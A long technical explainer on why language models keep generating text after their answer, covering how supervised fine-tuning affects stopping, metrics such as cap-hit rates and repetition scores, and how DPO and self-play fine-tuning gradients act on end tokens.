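The large fall in average answer length on NQ-Open probably has little to do with off-task text. Even before fine-tuning, no answer in any of the three sets was longer than 22 tokens, so the averages include no long runaway responses. The median on NQ-Open also fell, from 13 tokens to 4 after full SFT. Removing a few runaway answers would lower the average but barely move the median, so the typical answer must have become shorter. Most of the change likely comes from less verbose answers, such as a phrase instead of a full sentence.

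Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, directly counted runaway responses, meaning those that reached 4,000 tokens without an end token, on tasks that allow longer answers. They compared the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B on mathematics, coding, sentence completion and story writing. They generated 10,000 responses for each version and task.

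The rate for the pretrained versions ranged from 0.05%, for Qwen on stories, to 4.32%, for Gemma on coding. The instruction-tuned versions had no such responses in ten of the twelve combinations of model and task, and the highest rate in the other two was 0.12%. Yet the instruction-tuned versions generally wrote longer responses. A model can therefore get better at stopping while becoming wordier, and average length alone would not show the improvement.

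The pretrained models also stopped too early. Given a prompt asking for a creative solution to an overworked student's problem, the pretrained Llama produced only a question about how she could decide what to do, continuing the prompt as if it were an unfinished document. Pretrained models often returned nothing for coding prompts that ended with the marker that closes a block of code, so Cheng and colleagues removed the marker. These models could produce an end token, but they often produced it where a document might end instead of where a reply should.

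Instruction tuning brought a different kind of unwanted text. When the task was to complete a sentence, the tuned models often commented on the scene, offered to elaborate or asked what the user wanted.

This comparison can't isolate the effect of SFT, because instruction-tuned models like these have usually been through preference tuning too. It also misses shorter failures, because a response that answers the question, invents a new one and then ends with an end token after 300 tokens counts as having stopped normally.

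### When fine-tuning leaves the problem in place

Even when the training includes the end token and the software recognizes it, too little SFT can fail to stop the overrun. Erfanian and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on subsets of their data. On a test with gaps several lines long, cutting the original model's outputs raised edit similarity from 0.487 to 0.715. After SFT on 5,000 examples, cutting raised it from 0.200 to 0.613. This much larger gain suggests that the overrun had become worse. On Delulu, whose gaps are more like the training data, the gain from cutting shrank. After 50,000 examples, it had almost disappeared on both tests.

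A developer who stopped at 5,000 examples could therefore reasonably blame SFT for the extra text, even though more of the same training would have removed it. The number of examples needed varies by task. Seven bar-exam questions were enough to end the loops in Llama 2 and Llama 3, but those models were trained on each question ten times and every answer followed a set format, while the infilling models were trained on each example only once.

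Examples of the wrong length can also teach a model to stop in the wrong place. Most of the infilling training targets were a single line. After SFT on all 100,000 examples, the 3-billion-parameter model's exact match on multi-line gaps fell from 27.1% to 11.0%, and truncating its outputs made no difference. Erfanian and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to write short completions everywhere. The larger model improved on the same test, from 16.1% to 22.9%.

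Examples that go on too long should have the opposite effect. Han's experiment compared two versions that differed only in the answers they learned from. The version trained against saying too little was less likely to stop after a sufficient answer than the version trained to answer in proportion.

Open-ended chat is probably the hardest case, because an answer may have several reasonable endings. Suppose half the training answers to simple questions end after stating a fact and half go on to explain it. A model that fits this data well will give the end token a probability of about 0.5 after the fact is stated. Continuing is not an error, but the model then has to recognize a later ending that varies between answers. Filling a gap in code or writing a bar-exam answer in a set format provides much clearer cues about where to stop.

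Training on text without such cues can leave a model unable to finish, even when the data includes end tokens. This happened to a GPT-2 model that Welleck and colleagues fine-tuned on Wikipedia passages, though a small, old model continuing passages is weak evidence about current chat models.

No published study appears to have counted text after the answer in open-ended chat before and after SFT. Fernandes and colleagues say they didn't test their models for chat. Cheng and colleagues included an open-ended story-writing task in their comparison, but they counted only responses that reached the cap. The evidence that SFT cures the problem is therefore strong for short answers and fixed formats that resemble the training examples. For long, varied conversations, the evidence is mostly the low rate of runaway responses in released models, which have usually had preference tuning as well.

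## How much does the extra text add to response length, and how is it measured?

A model that nearly always stops can still write much longer responses on average, because the few that miss the stop can be very long. Suppose the model stops at the end of its answer with probability $p$. If it misses, it writes another token, and at each position after that it stops with probability $q$. The extra text then has $k$ tokens with probability $(1-q)^{k-1}q$, which gives it a mean length of $1/q$. Only a share $1-p$ of responses have any extra text, so the mean addition per response is

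$$E[\text{extra tokens}] = \frac{1-p}{q}$$

| Stops at the end of the answer ($p$) | Stops at each later token ($q$) | Mean addition |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.001 | 100 tokens |
| 0.99 | 0.001 | 10 tokens |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 2 tokens |

In the last row, one response in ten still has extra text, which averages 20 tokens, long enough for an invented question. Averaged over all responses, this adds only 2 tokens, which would hardly show up in a comparison of lengths.

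The formula does not account for the length cap. A cap that leaves room for at most $M$ extra tokens multiplies the mean addition by $1-(1-q)^M$. With a 40-token answer and a cap of 2,048 tokens, the mean addition in the first row falls from 100 tokens to about 87.

Extra tokens also use energy. Alyosify, Imbabi and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Truncation* that a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model uses about 1.9 joules per token on one type of graphics card. At that rate, 100 extra tokens per response would use about 53 kilowatt-hours per million responses.

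### Why average length misleads

Suppose 95 of 100 answers end at 40 tokens and five run to a 2,048-token cap. The mean is 0.95 × 40 + 0.05 × 2,048 = 140.4 tokens, but the median is 40. If the developer raises the cap to 8,192 and the same five run to it, the mean becomes 447.6, although the model hasn't changed. Mean lengths from tests with different caps therefore aren't comparable. The median isn't sensitive enough, since it would stay at 40 even if 49 of the 100 answers ran to the cap.

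The mean response length can exceed the median because of the ordinary spread of lengths, so a gap between them doesn't prove that a model fails to stop. Chen (2026), in *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool*, ran Llama-3.3-70B 30 times on each of 500 mathematics problems, with a cap of 65,536 tokens. The median response had 463 tokens and the mean was about 633. Only six of the 15,000 responses reached the cap, and leaving them out lowers the mean by about 26 tokens, so most of the gap comes from the ordinary spread. The 99th percentile was 2,039 tokens, which doesn't reveal the six capped responses.

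Those six responses had a much larger effect on the amount of computation. In a transformer, each new token draws on all the earlier ones, so part of the computation grows with the square of the length. The six responses contain 4.15% of the tokens but account for 60.2% of the sum of squared lengths. That sum is only a proxy for computing time, but the measured times were similarly uneven. The first 14,989 responses took 31 minutes, and the last 11 took almost 40.

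Average length can also hide long outputs when most answers are short. In *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026), the fine-tuned models' outputs averaged 78–79% of the length of the reference answers, but 3–8% of the outputs ran to the 256-token limit.

A fall in average length does not show that a model has stopped adding off-task text. In *BenchOverflow*, Feiglin, Hutnik and Lapid (2026) added a reminder to be concise to ordinary chat prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash's mean response fell from 647 tokens to 51, but the share that an AI judge rated as full answers also fell, from 93.2% to 54.8%, so much of the lost text was part of the answer.

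### Responses that run to whatever limit is set

Very long responses can be too rare to measure with a few hundred prompts. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) searched in stages to estimate how often models write at least 20,000 tokens. They turned random numbers into 40-token prompts using a second, "surrogate" model's token representations, and ran 200 of these prompts. If at least 20 responses reached 20,000 tokens, they reported that share directly.

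Otherwise, they extended the sample to 1,000, kept the 10% of prompts with the longest responses, and generated variations of them that also produced responses at least that long. They repeated this until enough responses reached 20,000 tokens. Each round narrows the search to about a tenth of the previous group, so it multiplies the final share by 0.1.

For OLMo-3-7B, the longest tenth of the first responses had at least 479 tokens, and the longest tenth of the next sample had at least 992. In the third sample, 38.5% reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimated share of responses to random prompts that get that long is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.385, or 0.385%. The estimate used 2,800 responses. The same number of random prompts would have produced only about 11 that long.

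The first column of rates below uses the same surrogate for every model, so every model received prompts from the same distribution. In the second column, each model is its own surrogate, except for Qwen3.8-27B and Nemotron-3.5-Lightning, which use a different small Qwen model.

| Model | At least 20,000 tokens, shared surrogate | At least 20,000 tokens, other surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 100% | 100% |
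| Qwen3.5-9B | 38.5% | 99.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.0% | 35.0% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 9.0% | 1.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 7.2% | 8.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.8% | 30.5% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 1.6% | 0.39% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.3% | not tested |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 0.93% | 54.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.39% | 0.33% |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 0.13% | 0.67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.03% | not tested |

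These rates are weak evidence about ordinary use, because the prompts are strings of characters from mixed scripts with no clear request, and changing the surrogate moved Nemotron-Nano's rate from under 1% to over 50%. Eshra and colleagues warn against reading the rates as prevalence in deployment.

Many of the long responses also have no text after an answer. In nearly every GPT-5.4 response that reached the limit, hidden reasoning used up all the tokens, so the user would have seen nothing. One Mistral response, though, clearly continued off task. After about 240 tokens, the model wrote a new message thanking it for its response and asking for an overview of US history. It then began to answer, and the invented exchange continued for another 19,697 tokens.

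Eshra and colleagues then raised the threshold and the limit together. With the shared surrogate, 11.5% of the DeepSeek model's responses reached 100,000 tokens, compared with 16.0% that had reached 20,000. They conclude that a response that fails to end tends to continue until it reaches the limit, wherever that is set. The smaller estimates are rough. For two of the four models tested this way, the estimated rate was higher at the higher threshold.

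So $q$ isn't constant. If it stayed at 0.001, a response at 20,000 tokens would have about a $10^{-35}$ chance of reaching 100,000. Judging from the DeepSeek figures, the chance is about 72%, which corresponds to a $q$ of about 0.000004. The formula works for extra text that ends by itself, but if the text loops, it is safer to assume that the response continues to the cap.

### Counting responses that hit the cap

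The cap-hit rate is the share of responses that the software cuts off at the length limit. It is easy to collect because the software usually records why each response ended. Feiglin and colleagues use a variant: the share of responses longer than 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000 tokens. This also includes long responses that end on their own.

The cap-hit rate doesn't count overruns that end before the token cap. With $p = 0.9$, $q = 0.001$ and a 2,048-token cap, 10% of responses have extra text, but only about 1.3% reach the cap. With $q = 0.05$, almost none do.

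The share of responses that hit the token cap also includes good answers that needed more tokens. In *CleanScore* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model hit a 320-token cap on 29.8% of grade-school mathematics questions. In a rerun where no response was cut off, its score rose from 0.710 to 0.930. Feiglin and colleagues' prompts ask, for example, for 1,200 trivia questions in one response, so a model can reach the cap by doing what the user asked.

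Developers can tell the two apart by rerunning the same prompts with a higher cap or by reading the end of each capped response. Chen checked the last 4,096 tokens of all 31 capped responses from three models. In 25 of the responses, those tokens consisted entirely of an exactly repeating sequence.

Some studies exclude responses that hit the length cap. *LatentMD* (2026), which tests whether models format text correctly, excludes about 12–13% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's responses for this reason and none from GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4. Some of the excluded responses were loops and others were just long. A study of off-task continuation that excluded capped responses would discard its worst cases.

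### Detecting repetition and invented turns

Repetition scores measure how often a response reuses the same short sequences of tokens. The score in Eshra and colleagues' study is

$$r = 1 - D_2 D_3 D_4$$

where $D_n$ is the number of distinct sequences of $n$ tokens divided by the total number of such sequences. If a response consists of one varied passage written five times, each $D_n$ is about 0.2 and the score is about 0.992, just above the study's threshold of 0.99.

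A repetitive response can stay below the threshold if a few words change each time. One Qwen3.5 response repeated a question about whether to mention something, with a new item each time, until it reached the 20,003-token limit, and it scored just under 0.99. A GPT-OSS response passed the threshold after 636 tokens because it repeated the word "Short" many times, but it then recovered and ended with a sensible request for clarification. An invented conversation that keeps changing the subject would score low. Some repetition is also wanted, and Alyosify and colleagues give the example of a song's chorus.

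Invented turns need a different check. A person or an AI judge reads each response and flags it if the model has written the user's next message. *AuditBench* (2026) reports the share of responses flagged before and after a repair to some preference data. In the worst-affected model, the repair lowered that share from 66.3% to 0.6%. The measure leaves out loops and unrelated text. It should work best when the new turn has a heading or speaker marker. The Smartlog model's stray questions would be harder to classify because they ran on in the same paragraph as the answer.

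AI judges also need checking against human readers. Alyosify and colleagues used a small model to judge whether sentences deleted from an answer could be recovered from the remaining text. The model passed their control tests but approved about nine in ten of the deletions they had judged harmful when they read them. Judging deletions is a different task from spotting invented turns, but the result shows that passing a control test doesn't guarantee a judge is reliable.

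### Scoring the answer with and without the extra text

If a task has reference answers, researchers can measure the effect of the extra text by scoring each output before and after cutting it to the reference length, as Erfanian and colleagues did for code infilling. This method works only if the answer comes first. It also cuts useful explanations along with invented questions, and open-ended chat often has no single correct length to cut to.

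A stable quality score doesn't prove that the removed text was unnecessary. Alyosify and colleagues tested a program that shortened answers by a fifth to a third by making models stop earlier. Quality stayed within margins they had set in advance. But when they examined the shortened answers to 17 prompts, all 56 removed sentences contained new material, and all 12 redundant sentences were still there. They recommend comparing any shortened answer with the original answer cut to the same length.

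Exact match is especially sensitive to stray text because it gives no partial credit. Fischer, Fürst and colleagues (2024), in *Question*, encountered this problem when they tested Llama models and GPT-4 Turbo on questions about short passages. They counted a response as correct only if it matched a reference answer exactly, ignoring capitals, punctuation, articles and extra spaces. In their sample prompt, the question is which religion Beyoncé was raised in and the answer is "Methodist". If a model writes "Methodist" and adds "Is there anything else I can do for you?", its exact match score is zero.

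Their other score, F1, gives partial credit. It combines precision, the share of the response's words that are correct, with recall, the share of the reference's words that appear in the response:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

In this example, recall is 1 but only one of the ten words is correct, so F1 is about 0.18.

The Llama models often added courtesies or made-up markers such as "[\ANSWER]". Fischer and colleagues wrote simple rules to strip them, and report that this "greatly improved" every score for these models, including exact match. They give no scores from before the change, so the size of the effect is unknown. GPT-4 Turbo needed no cleaning. These models are now old, and the study is mainly useful as an early example of a scoring problem that still occurs, as in the BBH case.

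### Measuring the stop probability

All the measures so far depend on what the model happened to write. *TD-DPO* (2026), a study of chat models for autism therapy, measures the tendency to stop more directly. The researchers give the model a prompt $x$ and the complete reference answer $y^*$, and read off the probability of the end token:

$$p_0 = P(\text{end} \mid x, y^*)$$

They then let the model continue for 16 tokens, always choosing the most likely next token, and record the stop probability after each. The first value corresponds to $p$ in the length formula, and the later values show how $q$ changes just after a missed stop.

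The study plots the median at each step, but a median can again hide a minority of failures. A model that stops reliably on 95% of prompts and never on the other 5% would have an excellent median. So the researchers also report the share of prompts on which the stop probability has never risen above a threshold $\tau$ by step $t$:

$$S_\tau(t) = \frac{\text{prompts with all of } p_0, p_1, \dots, p_t \text{ at or below } \tau}{\text{all prompts tested}}$$

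The thresholds are 0.3 and 0.5. If the end token's probability stays below 0.3 for all 16 steps of a prompt, that is a warning sign, but the model may still stop within those steps, because greedy decoding picks the end token whenever it ranks first, even at a probability of 0.2.

The test uses the reference answer, which may differ from what the model would have written. If the model would normally add a sentence of explanation, a low stop probability at the end of the reference answer isn't necessarily a fault. The probability can also look too low if the model ends its turns with a different token from the one measured, so researchers should add up the probabilities of all valid end tokens. Sixteen tokens are too few to show whether a response that misses the stop will end after one invented question or continue to the length cap.

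## How can preference tuning on reference answers teach a model to stop?

SFT never trains a model on the text it writes after it should have stopped. Preference tuning can, if the developer uses the model's own responses as the rejected answers and the reference answers as the chosen ones. When a response gives the right answer and then adds an invented question, the rejected and chosen answers differ exactly where the model should have stopped.

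### The DPO loss

DPO trains on a prompt $x$, a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ (for "win" and "lose"). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, defined the loss as

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\,[\log \sigma(m)], \qquad m = \beta\,[g(y_w) - g(y_l)], \qquad g(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with weights $\theta$, assigns to the whole answer $y$. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability under the reference model, usually the original SFT model. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all the pairs, and $\sigma(m) = 1/(1+e^{-m})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant $\beta$, typically 0.1, controls how strongly the loss ties the model to the reference model.

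The function $g$ is an answer's gain in log probability since training began. The margin $m$ is the chosen answer's gain minus the rejected one's, multiplied by $\beta$. At the start the two models are identical, so the margin is 0 and the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. If training doubles the chosen answer's probability and halves the rejected one's, the margin with $\beta = 0.1$ is about 0.14 and the loss falls to 0.63.

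The formula comes from an older two-stage method. Developers first train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the language model to produce high-reward answers while staying close to the reference model. Ideally, the second stage produces a model $\pi$ that gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, where $r$ is the reward. Rafailov and colleagues solved this for the reward, which equals $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Subtracting one answer's reward from the other's cancels the constant, so DPO needs no separate reward model.

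The gradient shows what a training step does:

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\,\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\big]$$

The step raises the chosen answer's log probability and lowers the rejected one's, weighting both changes by $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the weight starts at 0.05 and shrinks as the margin $m$ grows. Rafailov and colleagues found that training without this weight can make the model's text degenerate.

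An answer's log probability is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities. Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* that this gives every token in a pair the same weight. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists padding as the only part of the responses that gets no gradient. In standard DPO, the end token therefore counts like any other token.

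### Self-play fine-tuning

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, turned this kind of loss into a method that needs only SFT data. They call it SPIN, and it works as follows:

1. Start with a model that has finished SFT, along with prompts and reference answers from its training data.
2. Have the model answer each prompt.
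3. Pair the answers, with the reference answer as chosen and the model's own as rejected.
4. Train the model on these pairs, with a frozen copy from before this round as the reference model.
5. Go back to step 2 with the newly trained model.

With a logistic loss, each round has the same form as DPO. The name describes training as a game in which the new model learns to tell human answers from the old model's, and the old model's successor then produces answers that are harder to tell from human ones.

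Chen and colleagues tested SPIN on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model already fine-tuned on a large set of conversations. With 50,000 prompts from that set, SPIN raised the model's average score on six benchmarks from 58.14 to 63.16 over several rounds. More SFT on the conversations added less than one point. The benchmarks test knowledge and reasoning, not whether the model stops, so these results don't show that SPIN removes off-task continuation, though its loss gives a reason to expect that it might.

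### Where the two answers part

Suppose the reference answer is $a$ followed by the end token $E$. The model writes $a$, then stray tokens $z_1$ to $z_n$, then $E$. In the earlier example, $a$ is "The sun." and the stray text might be "Which planet is largest?", so $z_1$ is "Which". The difference between the two log probabilities is

$$\log \pi(E \mid x, a) - \log \pi(z_1 \mid x, a) - \sum_{i=2}^{n} \log \pi(z_i \mid x, a, z_{<i}) - \log \pi(E \mid x, a, z_{1:n})$$

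The terms for $a$ are missing because they are the same in both answers and cancel. The same happens in the reference model.

The first two terms concern the position right after "The sun.", where one answer stops and the other goes on. A language model gives each token a raw score $s$ and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, so that $\log \pi(k) = s_k - \log \sum_j e^{s_j}$. Both tokens come from the same softmax, so the sums cancel too:

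$$\log \pi(E \mid x, a) - \log \pi(z_1 \mid x, a) = s_E - s_{z_1}$$

The gradient of this difference is +1 for the end token's score, -1 for the score of "Which", and 0 for every other token's score. These values don't depend on the tokens' probabilities. *A Gradient Analysis Framework for Rewarding Good and Penalizing Bad Examples* (2024) proves the related general result that the gradients of two samples differ only through their softmax distributions and their target tokens. Here the distributions are identical, so the gradients differ only through the target tokens.

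SFT pushes the end token's score up by only $1-p$ (the derivative given earlier), where $p$ is the stop probability. The table compares this with the push from one DPO pair in which the model kept writing past the answer, before multiplying by the DPO weight.

| Stop probability after the answer | SFT push on $E$ | DPO push on $E$, one overrun pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 |
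| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 1 |

For a model that rarely misses a stop, DPO pushes much harder than SFT on each overrun pair, but such pairs are rare. At a stop probability of 0.99, about 99 of 100 sampled responses to this prompt will be "The sun." and the end token, and these contribute nothing because they match the reference answer exactly. The hundredth contributes 1, so the average is 0.01, the same as in SFT. At the start of each SPIN round, the average push always equals the SFT push times the DPO weight, as long as the software samples from the model's full distribution.

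The two methods differ after that first step. If training raises the stop probability to 0.999, the SFT push falls to 0.001. The average DPO push stays near 0.01 until the DPO weight falls, because the saved overrun is still in the data. With $\beta = 0.1$, that weight halves only after the chosen answer has become about 59,000 times more likely relative to the rejected one. A developer can also discard the 99 uninformative pairs and train only on overruns, which SFT cannot do.

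We can't infer much about how fast a model learns from the raw gradient sizes, because developers use different learning rates for SFT and DPO, and the usual optimizer rescales the gradients.

A push that doesn't fade with probability can do harm when the two answers first differ in a fact rather than in where they end. If one answer has "buses" where the other has "cars", training widens the gap between the two words' scores whether or not the model has any basis for choosing. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Alignment Paradox* that preference tuning makes models overconfident in this way. Across five model families, the instruction-tuned versions made 10 to 35 times as many factual errors with at least 95% confidence as the base versions did. Those models had also been through SFT, so DPO isn't responsible for the whole increase. But when Huang and colleagues limited the growth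 of the gap during DPO, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral made up to 35.3% fewer confident errors than with ordinary DPO. Developers do want a large gap for the end token after a finished answer.

### What happens to the rest of the stray text

The remaining terms lower the probability of the later stray tokens and of the final end token. Lowering the later tokens' probabilities increases the margin but does nothing to make the model stop after "The sun." Suppose the stray text has 50 more tokens and training cuts each one's probability by 20%. With $\beta = 0.1$, that alone raises the margin to about 1.1 and halves the weight. With 200 such tokens instead of 50, the weight falls to about 2% of its starting value. The loss is then near zero, even if the stop probability right after the answer has hardly changed. Long runaway responses can therefore be poor training examples, even though developers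 most want to prevent them.

The last term pushes the end token down after the stray text. The push is $-(1-q)$, where $q$ is the probability of stopping there, so it is small if the model reliably stops and large if it doesn't. The model may then become less likely to stop once it has missed the first chance. In the length formula from earlier, the mean number of extra tokens is $(1-p)/q$. For illustration, if $p$ rises from 0.9 to 0.98 but $q$ falls from 0.05 to 0.005, the share of responses with extra text drops from 10% to 2%, yet the mean number of extra tokens doubles from 2 to 4. A developer should therefore check both how often the model overruns and by how much.

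Cutting the rejected response shortly after the first stray token, and leaving off its end token, would avoid both side effects without changing the training signal at the point where the two responses diverge. A response that ran to the length limit already lacks a final end token, unless the software adds one when it formats the pair.

The pair must also contain the failure that the developer wants to fix. If the model wrote the end token correctly but the software ignored it, the rejected answer is $a$, then $E$, then the stray text. Both answers contain $a$ and $E$, so those terms cancel, and DPO only discourages text after an end token. It doesn't correct the generation settings that caused the fault.

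### When the model words its answer differently

Most pairs are less tidy than this one. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the prompt asks how most commuters travel in Southampton. The reference answer opens with a disclaimer about having no access to current data, then names buses. The SFT model's answer starts with "55% of commuters" and gives precise, possibly invented percentages. Nothing cancels because the answers differ from the first word.

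The reference answer and the model's own answer now end after different text, so the token probabilities at the two endings come from different softmax distributions. At the end of the reference answer, the push on the end token is $1-p$, as in SFT, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that token. At the end of the model's own answer, the effect depends on whether the model stopped there.

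If the model's rejected answer ran past its proper end, DPO pushes down the first stray token, which raises the end token's score in proportion to the end token's probability. With a stop probability of 0.9, the push is 0.9, almost as good as in the tidy case. If the rejected answer stopped properly, DPO pushes the end token down, because it lowers every token in that answer. The stop is penalized even though it was correct, because the rest of the answer was worse than the reference.

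If a model usually stops, most of the rejected answers end properly. Training then pushes the probability of the end token up after the reference answers and down after the model's own. If the network treats these two positions alike, the pushes largely cancel, and the net effect depends on how often the model continued past the end of its answer.

### Reference answers the model would almost never write

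A human-written reference answer may be very unlikely under the model. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* that DPO can barely learn from such answers. They studied hallucinations in which a model describes an image falsely, but their argument concerns the DPO loss itself.

DPO measures how much each answer's probability changes relative to the reference model. Suppose a reference answer starts with a probability of $10^{-40}$, and training raises it to $10^{-20}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, that change alone gives a margin of 4.6, which reduces the pair's gradient weight to 2% of its starting value. The loss is then close to zero, even though the model still has almost no chance of generating the answer.

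Yang, Luo and colleagues go further and say that a model can never learn a chosen answer whose probability under the reference model is close to zero, because the penalty for moving away from that model would be infinite. This holds only in the limit as the probability goes to zero, and a language model gives every answer some probability. Any long answer has a tiny probability. Even if every token has a probability of 0.5, a 40-token answer has a probability of about $10^{-12}$. The probabilities of individual tokens matter more than the total, and for stopping, the important one is that of the end token after a finished answer.

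They fix this by running SFT on the chosen answers before DPO. They had GPT-4V correct the model's descriptions with as few changes as possible, fine-tuned the model on the corrected and reference descriptions, and used the result as both the starting point and the reference model for DPO. With 4,800 examples, this made the 7-billion-parameter model hallucinate less on two benchmarks than the previous best method did with 16,000. Rafailov and colleagues had already recommended something similar in 2023 for cases where no SFT model is available.

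SPIN avoids much of this problem because it starts from a model fine-tuned on the same reference answers. But a model whose end token was masked during SFT may assign high probability to a reference answer only up to the end token, which it never learned to produce. In that case, the developer should correct the SFT before trying preference tuning.

### When the model's answer matches the reference

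As SPIN succeeds, the model's answers come to resemble the reference answers, and the training signal weakens. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Triplets Better Than Pairs* that the loss is constant when the two answers are identical. Every model then has the same loss, so nothing keeps the model where it is, and they blame this for unstable training.

Chen and colleagues present nearly the same fact as an advantage. They prove that a model whose answers have the same distribution as the reference answers is at the minimum of the loss, so training stops there. The two claims are compatible because the effect depends on how much the good answers to a prompt vary. If a prompt has many good answers, the two answers in a pair can still differ even when the distributions match, and the logistic loss penalizes the model for drifting away. If a prompt has only one answer, such as "The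 sun." and the end token, the two answers in every pair are identical and the loss does not penalize drift. SPIN therefore does the least to preserve short factual answers once the model has learned them, even though stopping is easiest to learn on those answers. Training on other prompts could make the model stop less reliably after them.

Wang and colleagues also found a mismatch between the loss and what the model writes. During their SPIN runs, the reference answers had higher rewards than the model's own answers but lower probabilities, because the reward measures only the change in an answer's probability. If the stop probability rises from 0.001 to 0.01 while the probability of "Which" falls from 0.9 to 0.8, stopping earns a much higher reward, but the model will still usually write "Which".

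Their alternative, T-SPIN, adds a third answer to each pair, written by the original model before the first round. The loss favors the reference answer over the latest model's answer, and the latest answer over the original one. If the latest model stops correctly after "The sun." but the original model didn't, the first comparison no longer provides a training signal. The second still includes the original model's extra text, so it keeps raising the end token's probability.

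T-SPIN also drops the reference model and compares plain log probabilities, which removes the mismatch but may weaken the signal from long overruns. Each extra token lowers an answer's log probability, so fifty stray tokens with a typical probability of 0.5 put the longer answer about 35 below the shorter one. If the loss multiplies this gap by 0.1, the pair's weight starts at 6% of what it would be with no gap. Wang and colleagues found that T-SPIN beat SPIN on general benchmarks and was more stable from round to round, but those tests don't establish its effect on stopping.

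A simpler safeguard is to keep old mistakes in the data. Alami, Abubaker and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models*, noticed that SPIN's published code does this by drawing the rejected answers from the last two models instead of only the latest. In tests on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, they confirmed that this mixture was needed. They also got promising results by drawing on all the earlier models. Using older models' answers keeps an overrun among the rejected answers for longer after the model stops producing it.

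### Why some developers leave end tokens out of the DPO loss

When Meta trained Llama 3 with DPO, it masked the end tokens and the header tokens that mark who is speaking from the loss, in both the chosen and rejected answers. When those tokens were included, Meta had seen models repeat themselves at the end of a response or suddenly produce an end token. Meta hypothesizes that tokens found in both answers create conflicting training objectives, since DPO raises and lowers their probability at the same time. *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025), on a family of Chinese language models, describes the same masking for the same reason.

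The two pushes conflict when both answers end properly but differ in wording, and they become unequal over time. The push up after the chosen answer is $1-p$, where $p$ is the stop probability, so it shrinks as that probability rises. The push down after the rejected answer has the same formula, so it grows as the stop probability there falls. If that probability drops from 0.9 to 0.5, the push down increases fivefold, from 0.1 to 0.5. A model could lose its ability to stop after some kinds of answer this way, which would fit the repetition that Meta saw.

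*InfoPO* (2025) makes a broader version of this argument. As the rejected answer becomes less likely, its gradient outweighs the chosen answer's, and the chosen answer can lose probability too if the two share tokens. The paper describes the gradient as growing extremely large, but the gradient on any one token's score can't exceed 1 before weighting. The imbalance still matters in the "The sun." example, because the terms for the answer itself cancel and DPO does nothing directly to protect "The sun." from changes elsewhere in the network.

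Researchers disagree about how much to mask. Saini and colleagues masked every token type that makes up more than 0.2% of the response tokens, mostly common words and punctuation. Their version beat standard DPO on several chat benchmarks. This rule would also mask an end token that appears once per response if responses averaged fewer than 500 tokens. *TD-DPO*, by contrast, reports longer outputs and more repetition after masking all tokens shared by the two answers in a pair.

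Masking the end tokens removes only part of the stopping signal from an overrun. In the "The sun." example, it removes the two terms for $E$ and leaves the terms for the stray text. The push on the score of "Which" is now $-(1-\pi(z_1))$, and the push on every other token's score equals that token's probability. The end token's score therefore still rises, but only in proportion to the token's current probability.

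This makes little difference to a model that already tends to stop. If the stop probability is 0.9, the push falls only from 1 to 0.9. But suppose the model gives "Which" a probability of 0.4, "What" 0.3 and the end token 0.2. The end token then gets a push of 0.2 and "What" gets 0.3, so training may partly replace one invented question with another. If some other token already dominates, the stop probability can fall, because that token's score rises faster than the end token's.

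Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give a toy example of the same weakness in whole answers. When the data prefers one answer over a second, DPO can still put probability on a third that appears nowhere in the data. Without masking, the pair in the "The sun." example prevents this where the two answers diverge, because training pushes up only the end token there.

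Masking the header tokens can remove even more of the training signal for stopping. If the model omits its end token and directly opens a user turn, the first stray token is a header token. With both end and header tokens masked, the loss has no term at the position where the model should have stopped, and only lowers the probability of the invented message that follows.

### Adding a likelihood term

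Both Meta and the TeleChat2 developers also added an SFT-style loss on the chosen answer, with a coefficient of 0.2. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the general form, which can be written for an answer of $|y_w|$ tokens as

$$L = L_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha\,\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

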